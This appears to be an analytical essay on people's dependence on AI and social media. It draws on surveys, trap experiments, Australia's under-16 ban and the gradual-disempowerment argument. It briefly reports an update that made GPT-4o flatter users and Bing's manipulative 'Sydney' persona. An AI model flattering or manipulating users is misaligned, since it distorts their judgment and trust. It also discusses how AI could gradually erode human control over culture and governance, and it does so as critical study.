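### Dependence, attachment or both

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares successive GPT models, draws on research about AI companions to interpret the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. But some users did complain about capability, including one quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) who thought the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Grief is not irrational either. Someone whose dog has died doesn't think other dogs are less capable, and nobody would expect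 a better dog to fully replace the one she lost.

Attachment can be reasonable, then, and it does not require dependence. Someone who has close friends and enjoyed talking to GPT-4o every evening may miss it badly and still be fine without it. She would be dependent if she had nowhere else to turn. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the Claude conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. If some of GPT-4o's users were in that position, they formed their preference for it when they had few alternatives, which is a reason to suspect that the preference was adaptive. Withdrawing the model abruptly would also harm them more than it would harm users with other support.

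Some features of AI companions make them hard to leave, even for people who want to. Knox and colleagues point out that these relationships have no natural end, whereas a friend may move away or a course of therapy may end. Users of Replika, an AI companion app, have described feeling guilty at the thought of deleting or neglecting their companion. Someone who stays out of guilt may have the will to undo her reliance but feel that acting on it would be cruel.

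The protesters probably included dependent users, people with a reasonable attachment, and some who were both. Their posts alone are not enough to tell how many there were of each. Researchers could have learned more by interviewing protesters before the retirement and again six months later. Those who still could not manage their work or their distress would have been dependent on GPT-4o, while those who had rebuilt the same routine with another chatbot would have been dependent on chatbots but not on GPT-4o in particular. Those who managed well and still missed GPT-4o would have been attached to it. The interviewers could also have explained that OpenAI had used people's approval to shape the model, and asked whether that changed how they felt about its warmth. Anyone who understood this and still valued the model would have come closer to endorsing the relationship.

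The #keep4o movement shows that chatbot users can see a loss, judge it harmful and campaign to reverse it, at least when it happens overnight and they remember what they had. But they were campaigning to get a chatbot back. Only about 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as other models or other ways to reach GPT-4o. OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o did not reduce people's reliance on AI much, since most users had already switched to its successor.

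## Young people who rely on AI and social media and resent them

Young people so far seem to be among those most troubled by dependence on AI. If people treat the conditions they first knew as normal, the young should instead mind a new dependence least, because they remember the least of what came before it. Soga and Gaston's review found that pattern in how people of different ages see the natural world.

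### Growing anger and steady use

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. About half (51%) used generative AI at least weekly and 19% never used it, much as in 2025. Young people's feelings about AI had changed a good deal since then.

| Feeling about AI | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | People who never use it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
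| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Anxious | About the same as in 2026 | 42% | 28% | 60% |

Eight in ten thought that AI designed mainly to finish tasks faster was likely to make learning more difficult in the future. That wording encouraged a pessimistic answer, and respondents weren't asked whether they expected to learn less themselves. But their other answers were also pessimistic. The share who agreed that AI can speed up their learning fell from 53% to 46%, and 42% thought it would hurt their ability to think carefully, a larger share than thought it would help. Among those with jobs, 48% said that the risks of AI at work outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier.

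These young people have noticed a possible harm and judge it to be one, but their use has not fallen. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Zach Hrynowski, who helped lead the research, interprets this as "reticent acceptance" that AI is here to stay. He adds in *Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026) that schools and workplaces are adopting AI, and that students feel they have to know it even if it makes them angry. Among school students, 52% expected to need AI for later study, up from 47%.

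If Hrynowski's explanation is right, the failure comes at the last of the five steps from harm to correction, where people want a change but cannot make it. But Gallup did not ask anyone what they would give up to use AI less, and the angriest people are mostly not the ones who depend on it. Anger among daily users was about the same as in 2025. If daily users made up 22% of the group in both years, anger among everyone else must have risen by about 11 or 12 points to produce the overall rise of nine. Daily users did become less excited (down 18 points) and less hopeful (down 11), but since they did not become angrier, Gallup's conclusion that negative feeling is rising even among frequent users is too strong.

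Some of the gap between users and non-users must come from people's feelings about AI affecting whether they use it. Getting used to AI could also make people less angry, but a survey that compares different people at one time cannot separate these explanations. Hrynowski says students are a little less angry and more hopeful when a teacher shows them a good way to use AI. They may have learned that AI can help them, which would bring them closer to endorsing it, or an adult's approval may have stopped them worrying about a harm that is still there. Testing what they can do without AI would help show which explanation is right.

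*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern had continued to rise in a June 2026 Pew survey. Among adults of all ages, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed there since. Brookings, an American think tank, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, roughly 20 points more than among people aged 65 and over. Generational amnesia would instead make younger people less worried than older people.

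Young people are sometimes reluctant to use AI for reasons other than harm. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,800 American office workers, in which 58% of those aged 29 or under used AI in their jobs, compared with 67% of Generation X (now in their mid-forties to early sixties). The article connects the reluctance to fear of stigma, which research suggests is justified. For example, a junior employee may avoid AI because her manager would think less of her work. Fortune (2026) cites a consumer survey in which 57% of young non-users were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomers who did not use it. But a young person who still does not use AI has probably decided against it, while many older non-users may not have tried it.

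The respondents to these surveys are also too old to test the generational prediction. The youngest in Gallup's survey were about ten when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the oldest had finished university, so they learned to write without a chatbot and can compare writing with and without one. Children who won't have that memory are now in primary school, and researchers won't be able to ask them about their careers or critical thinking for another ten years. The surveys do show that heavy exposure to AI in youth does not by itself make people content with it.

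### More dependence and weaker feelings

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), a study of older people, found something closer to adaptation. It followed 114 American adults for 14 months. All had taken part in an earlier experiment that required some of them to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day for five weeks. A year after the experiment ended, the two groups did not differ clearly in dependence or attitudes, so Suh and colleagues combined them.

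| Average score | June 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.17 |

Participants reported more dependence on AI, while their good and bad opinions of it both seemed to weaken. The rise in dependence was small and left the average near the bottom of the scale. Only 41% of participants had a higher score at the end than at the beginning. The people who dropped out were younger and more likely to have a mental-health condition, so the rise might have been different in the full group.

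These results and Gallup's could both be right, because the two groups barely overlap in age. Only three of the 114 participants were aged 18 to 25. Most were between 26 and 45, had formed their working habits before AI, and were not choosing a degree or first job that AI might change. The study also ended half a year before Gallup's survey, and it measured attitudes, by asking people how far they agreed with statements about AI, rather than feelings such as anger.

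Of the two, the study of adults fits adaptation better. People who are adapting to a dependence should object to it less as it grows, and these people apparently did. But their positive attitudes also weakened, which looks more like ordinary habituation, in which people stop having strong feelings about something they use all the time. Gallup's daily users similarly became less enthusiastic, while their anger stayed roughly level. The increase in anger, which fits adaptation worst, came mostly from people who use AI less.

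The designers of the questionnaire that Suh and colleagues used recommend reversing the negative items, so that a higher score means a less negative opinion of AI. Suh and colleagues interpret the fall from 3.45 to 3.17 as a weakening of negative attitudes. If they used the designers' scoring, the fall would mean that people had become more critical of AI, which would agree with Gallup's results. Readers can't tell from the published averages alone which scoring the study used, and the case for adaptation here depends on it.

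The study's participants mostly denied using AI because others did or because someone required it (an average of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5), and such pressure did not help explain who later found their use hard to control. Using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties explained much more, even among people whose original motives had been practical. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and loss of control at the same time, so they cannot say which came first. Dependence among these adults does not seem to have come mainly from trying to keep up with other people.

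### People who call themselves dependent and like AI

*Always Want to Use it for Everything*, which described young adults who felt their abilities weakening, shows that people can notice such a loss without resenting AI. Of its 290 participants, all aged 18 to 25 and living in the United States, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. These 74 liked AI more than the rest did. They found it more exciting, were keener to use it in their jobs and expected it to benefit society more.

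Participants associated dependence with turning to a chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save effort, and letting it do their thinking. One student knew that the answers would not help later but used a chatbot "to just get it over with". Others were getting better grades. A programmer who had noticed their coding skills declining also felt pressure to move faster, which made it not worth spending hours on a problem unaided.

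Their position differs from preference inversion because they do not deny the loss. The programmer may be a rational delegator. The student is harder to classify, because the chatbot improves her grade without teaching her what the course was meant to teach. She has lost little if a degree is worth having mainly for the grade, but if she will need the mathematics in two years, she is giving up something she would probably want later, as she partly admits.

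The 74 also mostly disagreed with the statements that psychologists use to measure dependence on AI, such as those about feeling uneasy without it. These statements come from scales derived from addiction research, but someone can be unable to write an essay without AI and still feel no craving for it. Suh and colleagues took their measure of dependence from one of the same scales, so their participants' low scores may not reflect much of what young adults mean by "dependence".

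### Paying for everyone to leave

Students might keep using something they dislike to avoid being the only one without it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues tested this with TikTok and Instagram. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how much the students would need to be paid, or would themselves pay, to have everyone's account at the college deactivated, including their own. Money was at stake, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

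TikTok users wanted to be paid about $55 on average to quit while others stayed, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They would have paid $24 on average for everyone to quit, and the average rose to $43 when students who did not use TikTok were included. Instagram users would have paid $6 for everyone to leave that platform, as Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports, and 58% of all students preferred a world without Instagram, while 57% preferred one without TikTok.

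A little algebra shows how the same person can give both answers. Let a be the value to a student of being on TikTok at a college where everyone uses it, relative to being at a college where nobody does. Let m be the harm to her of being off TikTok while everyone else is on it.

- To leave alone, she gives up a and suffers m, so she asks for a + m.
- To have everyone leave, she gives up only a. If a is negative, she will pay to be rid of it.

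She is in a collective trap when a is negative but a + m is positive. The averages for TikTok users are a = −$24 and a + m = $55, so m = $79. The app makes her worse off by $24 a month, but missing out would by itself make her worse off by $79, so she stays.

Many TikTok users kept the will to undo their use, provided that others stopped too. An economist who looked only at the $55 would miss this and conclude that TikTok brings its users a large benefit. Judging only by how much they used it, an observer might say they had adapted. When researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished nobody had, the most common answer was fear of missing out, but students also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction. Tech and Social Cohesion attributes the trap to addictive and coercive design, which may contribute, but the trap would exist without it.

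Users disagreed more than these averages suggest. About 40% of TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users did not count as worse off because of the platform. Students who welcome a four-week break may also not want to lose an app for good. Some may have been willing to pay because they thought TikTok was bad for other people, in which case their willingness would reflect a moral objection more than a trap.

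### Whether AI is a trap of the same kind

The nearest equivalent for AI is a study of parents. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI service for their teenager. Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers used AI. They would pay another $1.83 for each rise of ten percentage points, according to Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, or about $11 more at 80% than at 20%. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Parental Peer Pressure to Adopt AI May Harm Students* (2025) gives that increase as more than 60%, so parents would have paid at most about $18 when 20% of other teenagers used AI.

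That is strong evidence of pressure, and Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this kind of competition can spread a technology even if most people who adopt it would prefer a ban for everyone. But rising demand alone does not establish a trap, because parents may take other families' use as a sign that AI works. It is a trap only if parents would also be happier if no teenager had AI.

In a poll by the social media company Fizz, *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), 55.7% of American college students said they would permanently ban AI. Among those who used it several times a day, only one in five would ban it, and 67.6% said their schoolwork would become much harder without it. So most of the heaviest users depend on AI and do not want it gone. The fifth who would ban it may be trapped. Nearly half of heavy users felt significant pressure to use AI because they feared falling behind in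 the job market.

However, the poll overstates how many students are trapped. Respondents could say they would ban AI without having to give it up. Among those who wanted a ban, 35.4% gave environmental damage and data centres as the reason, which has little to do with their own reliance. People who answer a poll on a social app are also not a random sample, and only 5,282 of the 9,727 who began this one finished it.

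A more careful survey, *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), covered 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and 1,003 students at other American colleges between June and September 2026. Among the Dartmouth students, 92% agreed that AI harms writing skills. Many felt they had to use it to keep up with others, specifically on graded work done at home. Yet students also valued AI for explaining ideas and making practice quizzes, and they wanted colleges to teach them to use it well. They seem to want to be free of AI in take-home essays but keep it for studying, which a poll about banning AI altogether cannot show.

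Students at Dartmouth and elsewhere also reported much more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. Some probably understated their own misuse. But if students do overestimate how much others cheat, the pressure they feel is partly imaginary, and a college could relieve some of it by publishing anonymous figures on misuse. Students in Canada feel pressure too. UBC's *Student Use of AI*, which reports a 2026 survey at the University of British Columbia, found that heavy course loads and other people's expectations drove students to use AI despite worries about its accuracy and harms.

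A college could run the TikTok experiment with AI. It would ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month on their own, and then how much if everyone on their course gave it up too and the lecturer marked accordingly. If the second amount was far lower, or if students would pay for everyone to stop, the course could stop using AI for marked work. Students who asked for about as much in both cases would be using AI for what it does for them rather than to keep up with classmates, so a group agreement wouldn't make them more willing to give it up.

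### Australia's ban on social media for under-16s

Australia has tried to get a whole age group out of such a trap at once. The campaign for an age limit on social media grew during 2024, when the premier of South Australia proposed one and the national government took up the idea. Parliament passed the law in late November, about a week after the government introduced it, with the main opposition's support. Around three-quarters of Australians told pollsters they approved.

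Since 10 December 2025, the largest platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. A company that doesn't risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. Children can still see what a platform shows without a login, and the law does not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp.

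In January 2026, the government announced that companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. But the figure does not measure how many children stopped using social media. Many had several accounts, some of them probably abandoned, and a child who loses one can open another with a false age or borrow a parent's. To learn whether the ban has helped, researchers need to measure how children spend their time, sleep and feel, and compare the results with those from before it began.

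The theory of the trap suggests why evasion matters so much. Suppose a teenager feels as the average TikTok user in the American experiment did, and that the harm from missing out rises in proportion to the share of her friends still on the app. If a share q of them evade the ban, obeying it makes her worse off by $79 × q a month. Before the ban, TikTok made her worse off by $24. She gains from obeying only if 79q is less than 24, which means fewer than about 30% of her friends evade the ban. Above that, a child who obeys is worse off than before, while those who cheat keep most of what they had. The threshold means little for Australian teenagers because it comes from American college students, but a ban that many children evade could still hurt those who obey it.

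Few of the young people affected by Australia's social media ban had a say in it. Two 15-year-olds asked the High Court to strike the law down before it took effect, arguing that it restricted political communication. A 15-year-old at the time was born around 2010, the year Instagram appeared, and has never known a world without social media. The adults who voted for the ban remembered one and could compare their children's teenage years with their own. A society can evidently undo a habit its younger members have always had, if older people remember the alternative and have the power to bring it back. Their memories may not be accurate, though, since people are often fond of their own youth.

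The ban therefore shows little about whether young people can come to want such a reversal themselves. It would show more if researchers asked the same teenagers each year whether they would lift it for everyone. If they come to support the ban, that might be because they like life without the apps, or only because they have got used to the rule, as Swedes did with congestion charges. Children who turn 13 under the ban will be worth asking separately, because they have no accounts to miss and may see a childhood without social media as normal.

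The adults who chose the reversal also gave up little, because they kept their own accounts. They would give up almost as little with a similar limit on AI in schools, as long as it applied only to children. Limits on AI at work would be harder to pass, because the people voting for them would have to give up something they use themselves.

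## Whole societies that rely on AI: the argument and the objections

The adults behind Australia's ban remembered life before social media and gave up little themselves. In a society where people of every age had always relied on AI, nobody would have either advantage. No such society exists yet, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how one could come about through gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly takes over much of the work of the economy, the state and culture, and people lose their influence over all three. This could happen without AI turning hostile or suddenly becoming much more capable.

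### How culture could stop tracking human interests

Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, another version of the argument, argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. People sometimes object that the state will share out the money if AI takes their jobs, but this assumes that the state will still listen to them.

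Culture depends on people too. A story, custom or belief survives only if people pass it on, and one that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls this a weak but real guardrail. Although it did not stop foot-binding from lasting for centuries in China, it loosely ties a culture to the interests of the people who live by it.

AI could weaken people's influence over their culture by doing the making, choosing and discussing that people do now. In a hypothetical country in 2050, an AI system writes most bedtime stories to suit each child and picks the one for tonight. A child who wants to talk about the story in the morning talks to the device, which is never busy. A story can then spread widely without any parent liking it enough to retell it. People keep some influence because the story still has to hold children's attention, but children pay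 attention to plenty of things that no parent would choose to pass on.

Sahoo adds that AI can produce and test new material much faster than communities can learn what harms them, and that its output becomes training data for later systems. A real example is Sydney, the volatile, manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Within weeks Sydney had spread through the news and social media, and researchers found that they could easily get other companies' chatbots to behave like it. But Sydney doesn't fit Sahoo's definition of "memetic capture" as a process that people can no longer recognise, because it alarmed people almost at once.

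A less dramatic route may be more likely. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If such teams are more efficient, they could win most of the work that shapes the economy and culture, even if they express values that people working without AI would not. The change would be hard to see because a person's name would still be on every story.

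Governments could lose the ability to argue with AI in a similar way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author as *Memetic Capture*, describes how the time people spend deliberating starts to look wasteful once AI systems allocate resources. Officials then have a reason to delegate more, and eventually too few people have the expertise or standing to contest what AI decides.

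Even a very large transfer of decisions to AI need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, have replacements for the AI, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count disempowerment as permanent only when people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. But a society might have a realistic way to restore its influence and never want to use it.

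### The self-concealment argument

Sahoo argues that harm to culture conceals itself. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people want, so a culture that has turned against their interests may simply seem to them like one they enjoy. The argument has five premises:

1. People judge changes in their culture by preferences that the culture helped to form.
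2. As AI takes over more of culture, it will change those preferences.
3. Some of the cultural changes that AI brings will be bad for people.
4. Preferences will change so thoroughly that hardly anyone experiences the result as a loss.
5. People do not resist or reverse a change unless enough of them experience it as a loss.

Therefore, a society could go through a harmful cultural change, keep every means of reversing it and never use them.

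Culture clearly helps to form preferences. Sahoo goes further and says that culture constitutes them. If that were entirely true, people could not criticise the culture that raised them, yet they often do. Some wants also owe little to culture. A child can feel lonely without her father at bedtime even if her culture has no tradition of storytelling.

There is good evidence that AI can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people form preferences partly by using tools, following media and dealing with others. In one experiment it cites, researchers added automated agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs, but cooperation rose overall. That change was good, so AI's power to shape behaviour doesn't show that it will do harm. But the argument needs only some of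 the changes to be harmful, which seems likely enough.

People usually fight only the losses they feel, though there are exceptions. Australian adults acted on behalf of children, and many British people want lynx reintroduced even though they never missed them.

The weakest premise is that hardly anyone will experience the change as a loss. So far, people have complained a great deal about the digital technology they rely on. Young Americans became angrier about AI in 2026 while using it about as much as before, and many students would pay for everyone at their college to quit TikTok. Sahoo calls social media the nearest precedent and says its algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only two works for this, both from 2014, which cannot cover most of the period. Whether or not the claim is true, people have loudly resented those algorithms for years, so social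 media is a poor example of a harm that keeps people from noticing it.

Nearly everyone who complains about AI today remembers life without it. Later generations will not, and nobody knows how they will react. In *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, an essay collection from Imagining the Digital Future, Rosalie Day, co-founder of a company that serves clinical researchers, writes that future generations may accept displacement by AI as their lot. Maggie Jackson, who writes about attention, also considers complacency the biggest danger, but she is more hopeful because she thinks people adopt a technology without much thought at first and become more deliberate as public debate matures. Researchers could test Day's idea by asking each new cohort the same questions at the same age and seeing whether it objects to AI less than the one before.

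### Reverse adaptation

People could also stop minding a loss without AI changing their tastes at all. The political theorist Langdon Winner described how in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Normally, someone decides what she wants, picks a tool for it and judges the result by what she wanted. In what Winner called reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the means available. This can happen in four steps:

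1. People take the goal for granted and stop discussing it.
2. They put their effort into improving the means and measuring how well the means perform.
3. The measure registers only part of what they originally wanted.
4. They come to treat whatever the measure registers as the goal.

One of Winner's examples is the American college entrance test, which was multiple-choice and so could not measure how well students wrote. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would not value writing unless the test required it.

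The same could happen to parents in the invented country. They used to tell stories to be close to their children and to pass on family history, among other reasons. The device reports how many minutes the child took to fall asleep. After a few years, parents compare devices by that number, and a grandmother whose stories take 40 minutes seems bad at getting children to sleep.

These parents haven't forgotten anything, and nobody has persuaded them of anything. Recordings of old stories would not help them much, because they would judge the stories by their new standard and find them too slow. A written statement of what bedtime stories were for, agreed before the devices arrived, would be more useful.

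Large organisations also promote the needs they serve. In the 1970s, American power companies warned of an energy crisis while spending millions to advertise appliances that used a lot of electricity. Winner accepted that people really had such needs, but called the needs "not autonomous", since people had them largely because a system required it. He conceded that human needs have always depended on what was available, but thought organisations stimulated them far more deliberately than before.

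Winner presented reverse adaptation as a hypothesis and did not test how common it is. He also did not claim that it was inherently wrong, and some cases seem harmless. Cheap phone calls led people to want to speak to relatives abroad every week, and few of them would say that the telephone had corrupted their goals.

### Plato's complaint about writing

People have raised this kind of alarm before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god, Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that writing will weaken memory, because people who rely on it will stop practising theirs, and that they will seem wise without being so. Parents and teachers had similar worries about calculators. Since people came through both changes well enough, perhaps they will come through relying on AI too.

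Thamus was probably right that writing would make people remember less, since few readers today can recite an epic. He seems to have been wrong to think the trade was a bad one, but nearly everyone who says so grew up with writing. If AI users' approval of AI does not count because AI shaped it, then readers' approval of books does not count either, which is absurd. So people's approval of a technology must count for something even when the technology has shaped them. It counts for more when they can give reasons that someone without the technology could check, such as that a judge is less likely to misremember a law if it is written down.

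AI differs from writing because a book cannot write a sequel, choose its readers or discuss its contents with them. Sahoo argues that earlier technologies amplified and shaped people's cultural work, while AI could do that work in their place. When calculators arrived, teachers and parents decided which sums children should still learn to do by hand. A school board in 2050 might rely on an AI system's advice to decide how much children should write without AI.

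Thamus also tells Theuth that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of whether it will help or harm its users, because he is too fond of it. AI companies that study the effects of their own products are in Theuth's position.

### Whether later generations may be right to value different things

Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions they grew up in, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. A devout person from 1850 might think today's secular countries had lost something essential without noticing. Most people in those countries would disagree, and today's critics of AI could be just as wrong about the values of 2100.

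Criticising a future culture fairly requires a test that does not only hold it to the values of 2026. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers one in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, and she judges legitimacy by how a change comes about. In her examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but only Daniel directed the change and could have stopped it at any point. Finley's case is less clear, because a recommendation algorithm kept showing Finley videos about jazz until it became an obsession.

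In a society that relied on AI, many people's values would probably change as Finley's did. Ammann's test is also hard to apply across generations, because no child chooses her first culture the way Daniel chose to listen, whether her stories come from a parent or a device. If people had to choose their own values from the start, no upbringing would pass. It makes more sense to ask whether people can still slow, stop or redirect the change. In the invented country, a town that disliked the devices could go back to telling its own stories only if someone there still knew how.

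Ammann's warning about preventing legitimate change is an objection to some remedies. A device that chose stories only by what children already liked would keep their tastes from changing, as would a law that protected the culture of 2026 as it stood.

Some people think handing decisions to AI could be an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that is aligned with human aims. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, holds instead that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. He compares rule by a benevolent AI to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make good ones. His claim is too strong for single decisions. Someone with diabetes may be glad to let a pump set her insulin dose, because it frees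 her to think about other things. The claim is more plausible if AI makes nearly all the important decisions in a person's life.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people could not respond to problems as they emerge. People could respond as long as they still saw them as problems.

### Whether anything could refute the argument

If defenders of the argument take complaints as evidence that AI is harming people, and contentment as evidence that it has captured them, no evidence could count against the argument. They could then overrule anyone who approves of AI, which would also invite the charge of paternalism.

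Krook comes close to arguing in this way. He recalls that slaveholders in the American South defended slavery by saying that the people they enslaved were happy, and he answers that a person in captivity can never truly be happy. On that view, no report of happiness could matter. But Krook also quotes a better answer from Frederick Douglass, who wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass was saying that the slaveholders had their facts wrong, not that the slaves' happiness was the wrong kind, and he knew because he had been enslaved himself before he escaped.

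Unlike enslaved people, AI users do not risk violence if they complain, so there is much more reason to believe them when they say they are content. Researchers can still follow Douglass's example by listening to people who have given AI up.

Defenders of the argument should say in advance what would count against it. It would be seriously weakened if each new cohort objected to AI as much as the last one had at the same age, or if towns regularly went back when they could afford to. The argument would be much stronger if a society knew about a measured harm and still turned down an affordable alternative that most people who had tried both preferred. If those people preferred AI, the society might simply have endorsed AI.

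### Dissenters, archives and people who never used AI

Some people will always refuse to use AI, and archives will keep a record of life before it. A large society will probably always include people who feel the loss, but they may not have any influence.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whom Winner discusses at length, thought they would have little. He argued that people who despise the way of life that technology favours will be at a disadvantage whenever they compete with those who accept it. He also thought that any practice with no role in the technical system would die out or become a museum piece. The Amish, for example, have lived alongside American drivers for more than a century without persuading many of them to give up their cars. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse went further, arguing that technological society absorbs every kind of protest and makes it harmless.

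Marcuse's claim is hard to refute, because he could describe any protest as absorbed. But dissenters do sometimes get their way, as when the Green party got Stockholm its congestion charge trial. Jackson sees early resistance to AI in universities that are moving to oral or handwritten exams. Such a move keeps thousands of students in practice, whereas someone who refuses AI on her own keeps up only her own skills.

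Archives preserve information, but people have to want it enough to look for it. The fishers of Curaçao and Bonaire learned about past catches from stories, without having to look. A parent in 2050 could listen to recordings of grandparents telling stories, but only if she thought of it, and she would probably ask an AI system to find the recordings and pick out the best parts.

### Measuring how much influence people still have

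Public consultations, boycotts and elections work only if people recognise a harm, so Sahoo wants safeguards in place before preferences shift. These are proposals, and Sahoo reports no trials of them. The starting point is an index of human influence over culture, C, for each country or region:

C = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

The weights, w₁ to w₄, add up to 1. The other letters stand for these measures:

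- P is the share of people's attention that goes to work made by people.
- S is the share of decisions about what to distribute that people meaningfully oversee.
- R is the share of social time that people spend with each other and not with AI.
- D is the diversity of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture.

P, S and R measure what people do, whether or not they like it, so they could reveal a change that nobody minded. But they measure influence, not harm. R would fall if a lonely man started talking to a chatbot every evening, even if he was better off.

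D is less reliable because it compares AI with a human culture that AI may be changing. Sahoo measures diversity by Shannon entropy, which is log₂ n for n equally common traditions. Suppose people in the invented country tell stories from eight traditions in 2030, while the devices use only four. By 2050, people have come to tell stories the way the devices do.

| Year | People's stories | Devices' stories | D |
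|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8 traditions (entropy 3) | 4 traditions (entropy 2) | 0.67 |
| 2050 | 4 traditions (entropy 2) | 4 traditions (entropy 2) | 1 |

D has reached its maximum even though people no longer tell stories from half of the traditions. Sahoo acknowledges that the standard would then need resetting and gives the job to citizens' assemblies. By that time, many assembly members would have grown up with only four traditions.

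The index could also miss a slow decline. Sahoo would require a review whenever one of the four measures fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. If the limit were five points, P could fall by four points a year, from 90 to 50 in a decade, without triggering a review. Sahoo's claim that cultural harm cannot spread undetected for longer than the review period therefore fails for gradual change. Comparing each year with a fixed baseline year would solve this. If a review were required whenever a measure fell more than 15 points below its 2030 level, P would trigger one in the fourth year.

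Assemblies would also decide how much each kind of culture counts towards P. Suppose people make 20% of the music that gets the country's attention and 90% of the drama. With equal weights, P is 55%. If an assembly decides that music hardly matters and gives drama nine-tenths of the weight, P rises to 83%, even though people's share of each is unchanged. Publishing the index with its original weights as well would show how much of the rise came from the new weights.

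Any such index may cause reverse adaptation. Sahoo counts human oversight as meaningful only if people override the AI often enough, so a platform could pass by telling its staff to reject a quota of good recommendations.

### Approval, assemblies and renewal votes

Sahoo would also make developers show that a new class of cultural AI is safe before releasing it. The great advantage is that this check comes before people have adapted. Sahoo proves that a new class does no cultural harm during its review, but this is true only because nobody can release it until the review is over.

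Once reviewers had approved a class, companies could release products in it without another review. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users changed an existing product, so a rule about new classes would probably not have covered it. Reviewers in 2050 would also judge each new class by what they were used to, so they might approve, in small steps, changes that reviewers in 2030 would have refused. They could keep using the 2030 criteria, but that might block changes that people have good reason to want.

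The assemblies would consist of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, and regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions. Members could raise objections that nobody had asked about, which is an advantage over opinion polls. Winner describes being asked by a researcher about his attitudes to the gas company. He had none until the questions prompted him to form some, and the form had no room for his strong objection to private ownership of utilities.

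But the members of a citizens' assembly would come from the same population whose preferences had shifted. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended much wider access to abortion in 2017, and voters removed the constitutional ban the next year. The recommendation reflected how far opinion had moved since the ban began in 1983. An assembly in a country that had grown used to AI might likewise reflect its population's changed preferences and vote for more AI. Sahoo accepts that communities may legitimately choose this and sees no clean solution.

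Guaranteed seats for minorities would help, because some minorities will have kept other ways of living. Sahoo would also balance the membership by age, location and economic position, but not by how much people use AI. A country could reserve seats for people who use little or no AI, and ask the other members to spend some weeks without it before they vote. It would also have to protect the assemblies, since a society that treats deliberation as a burden may decide it can do without them.

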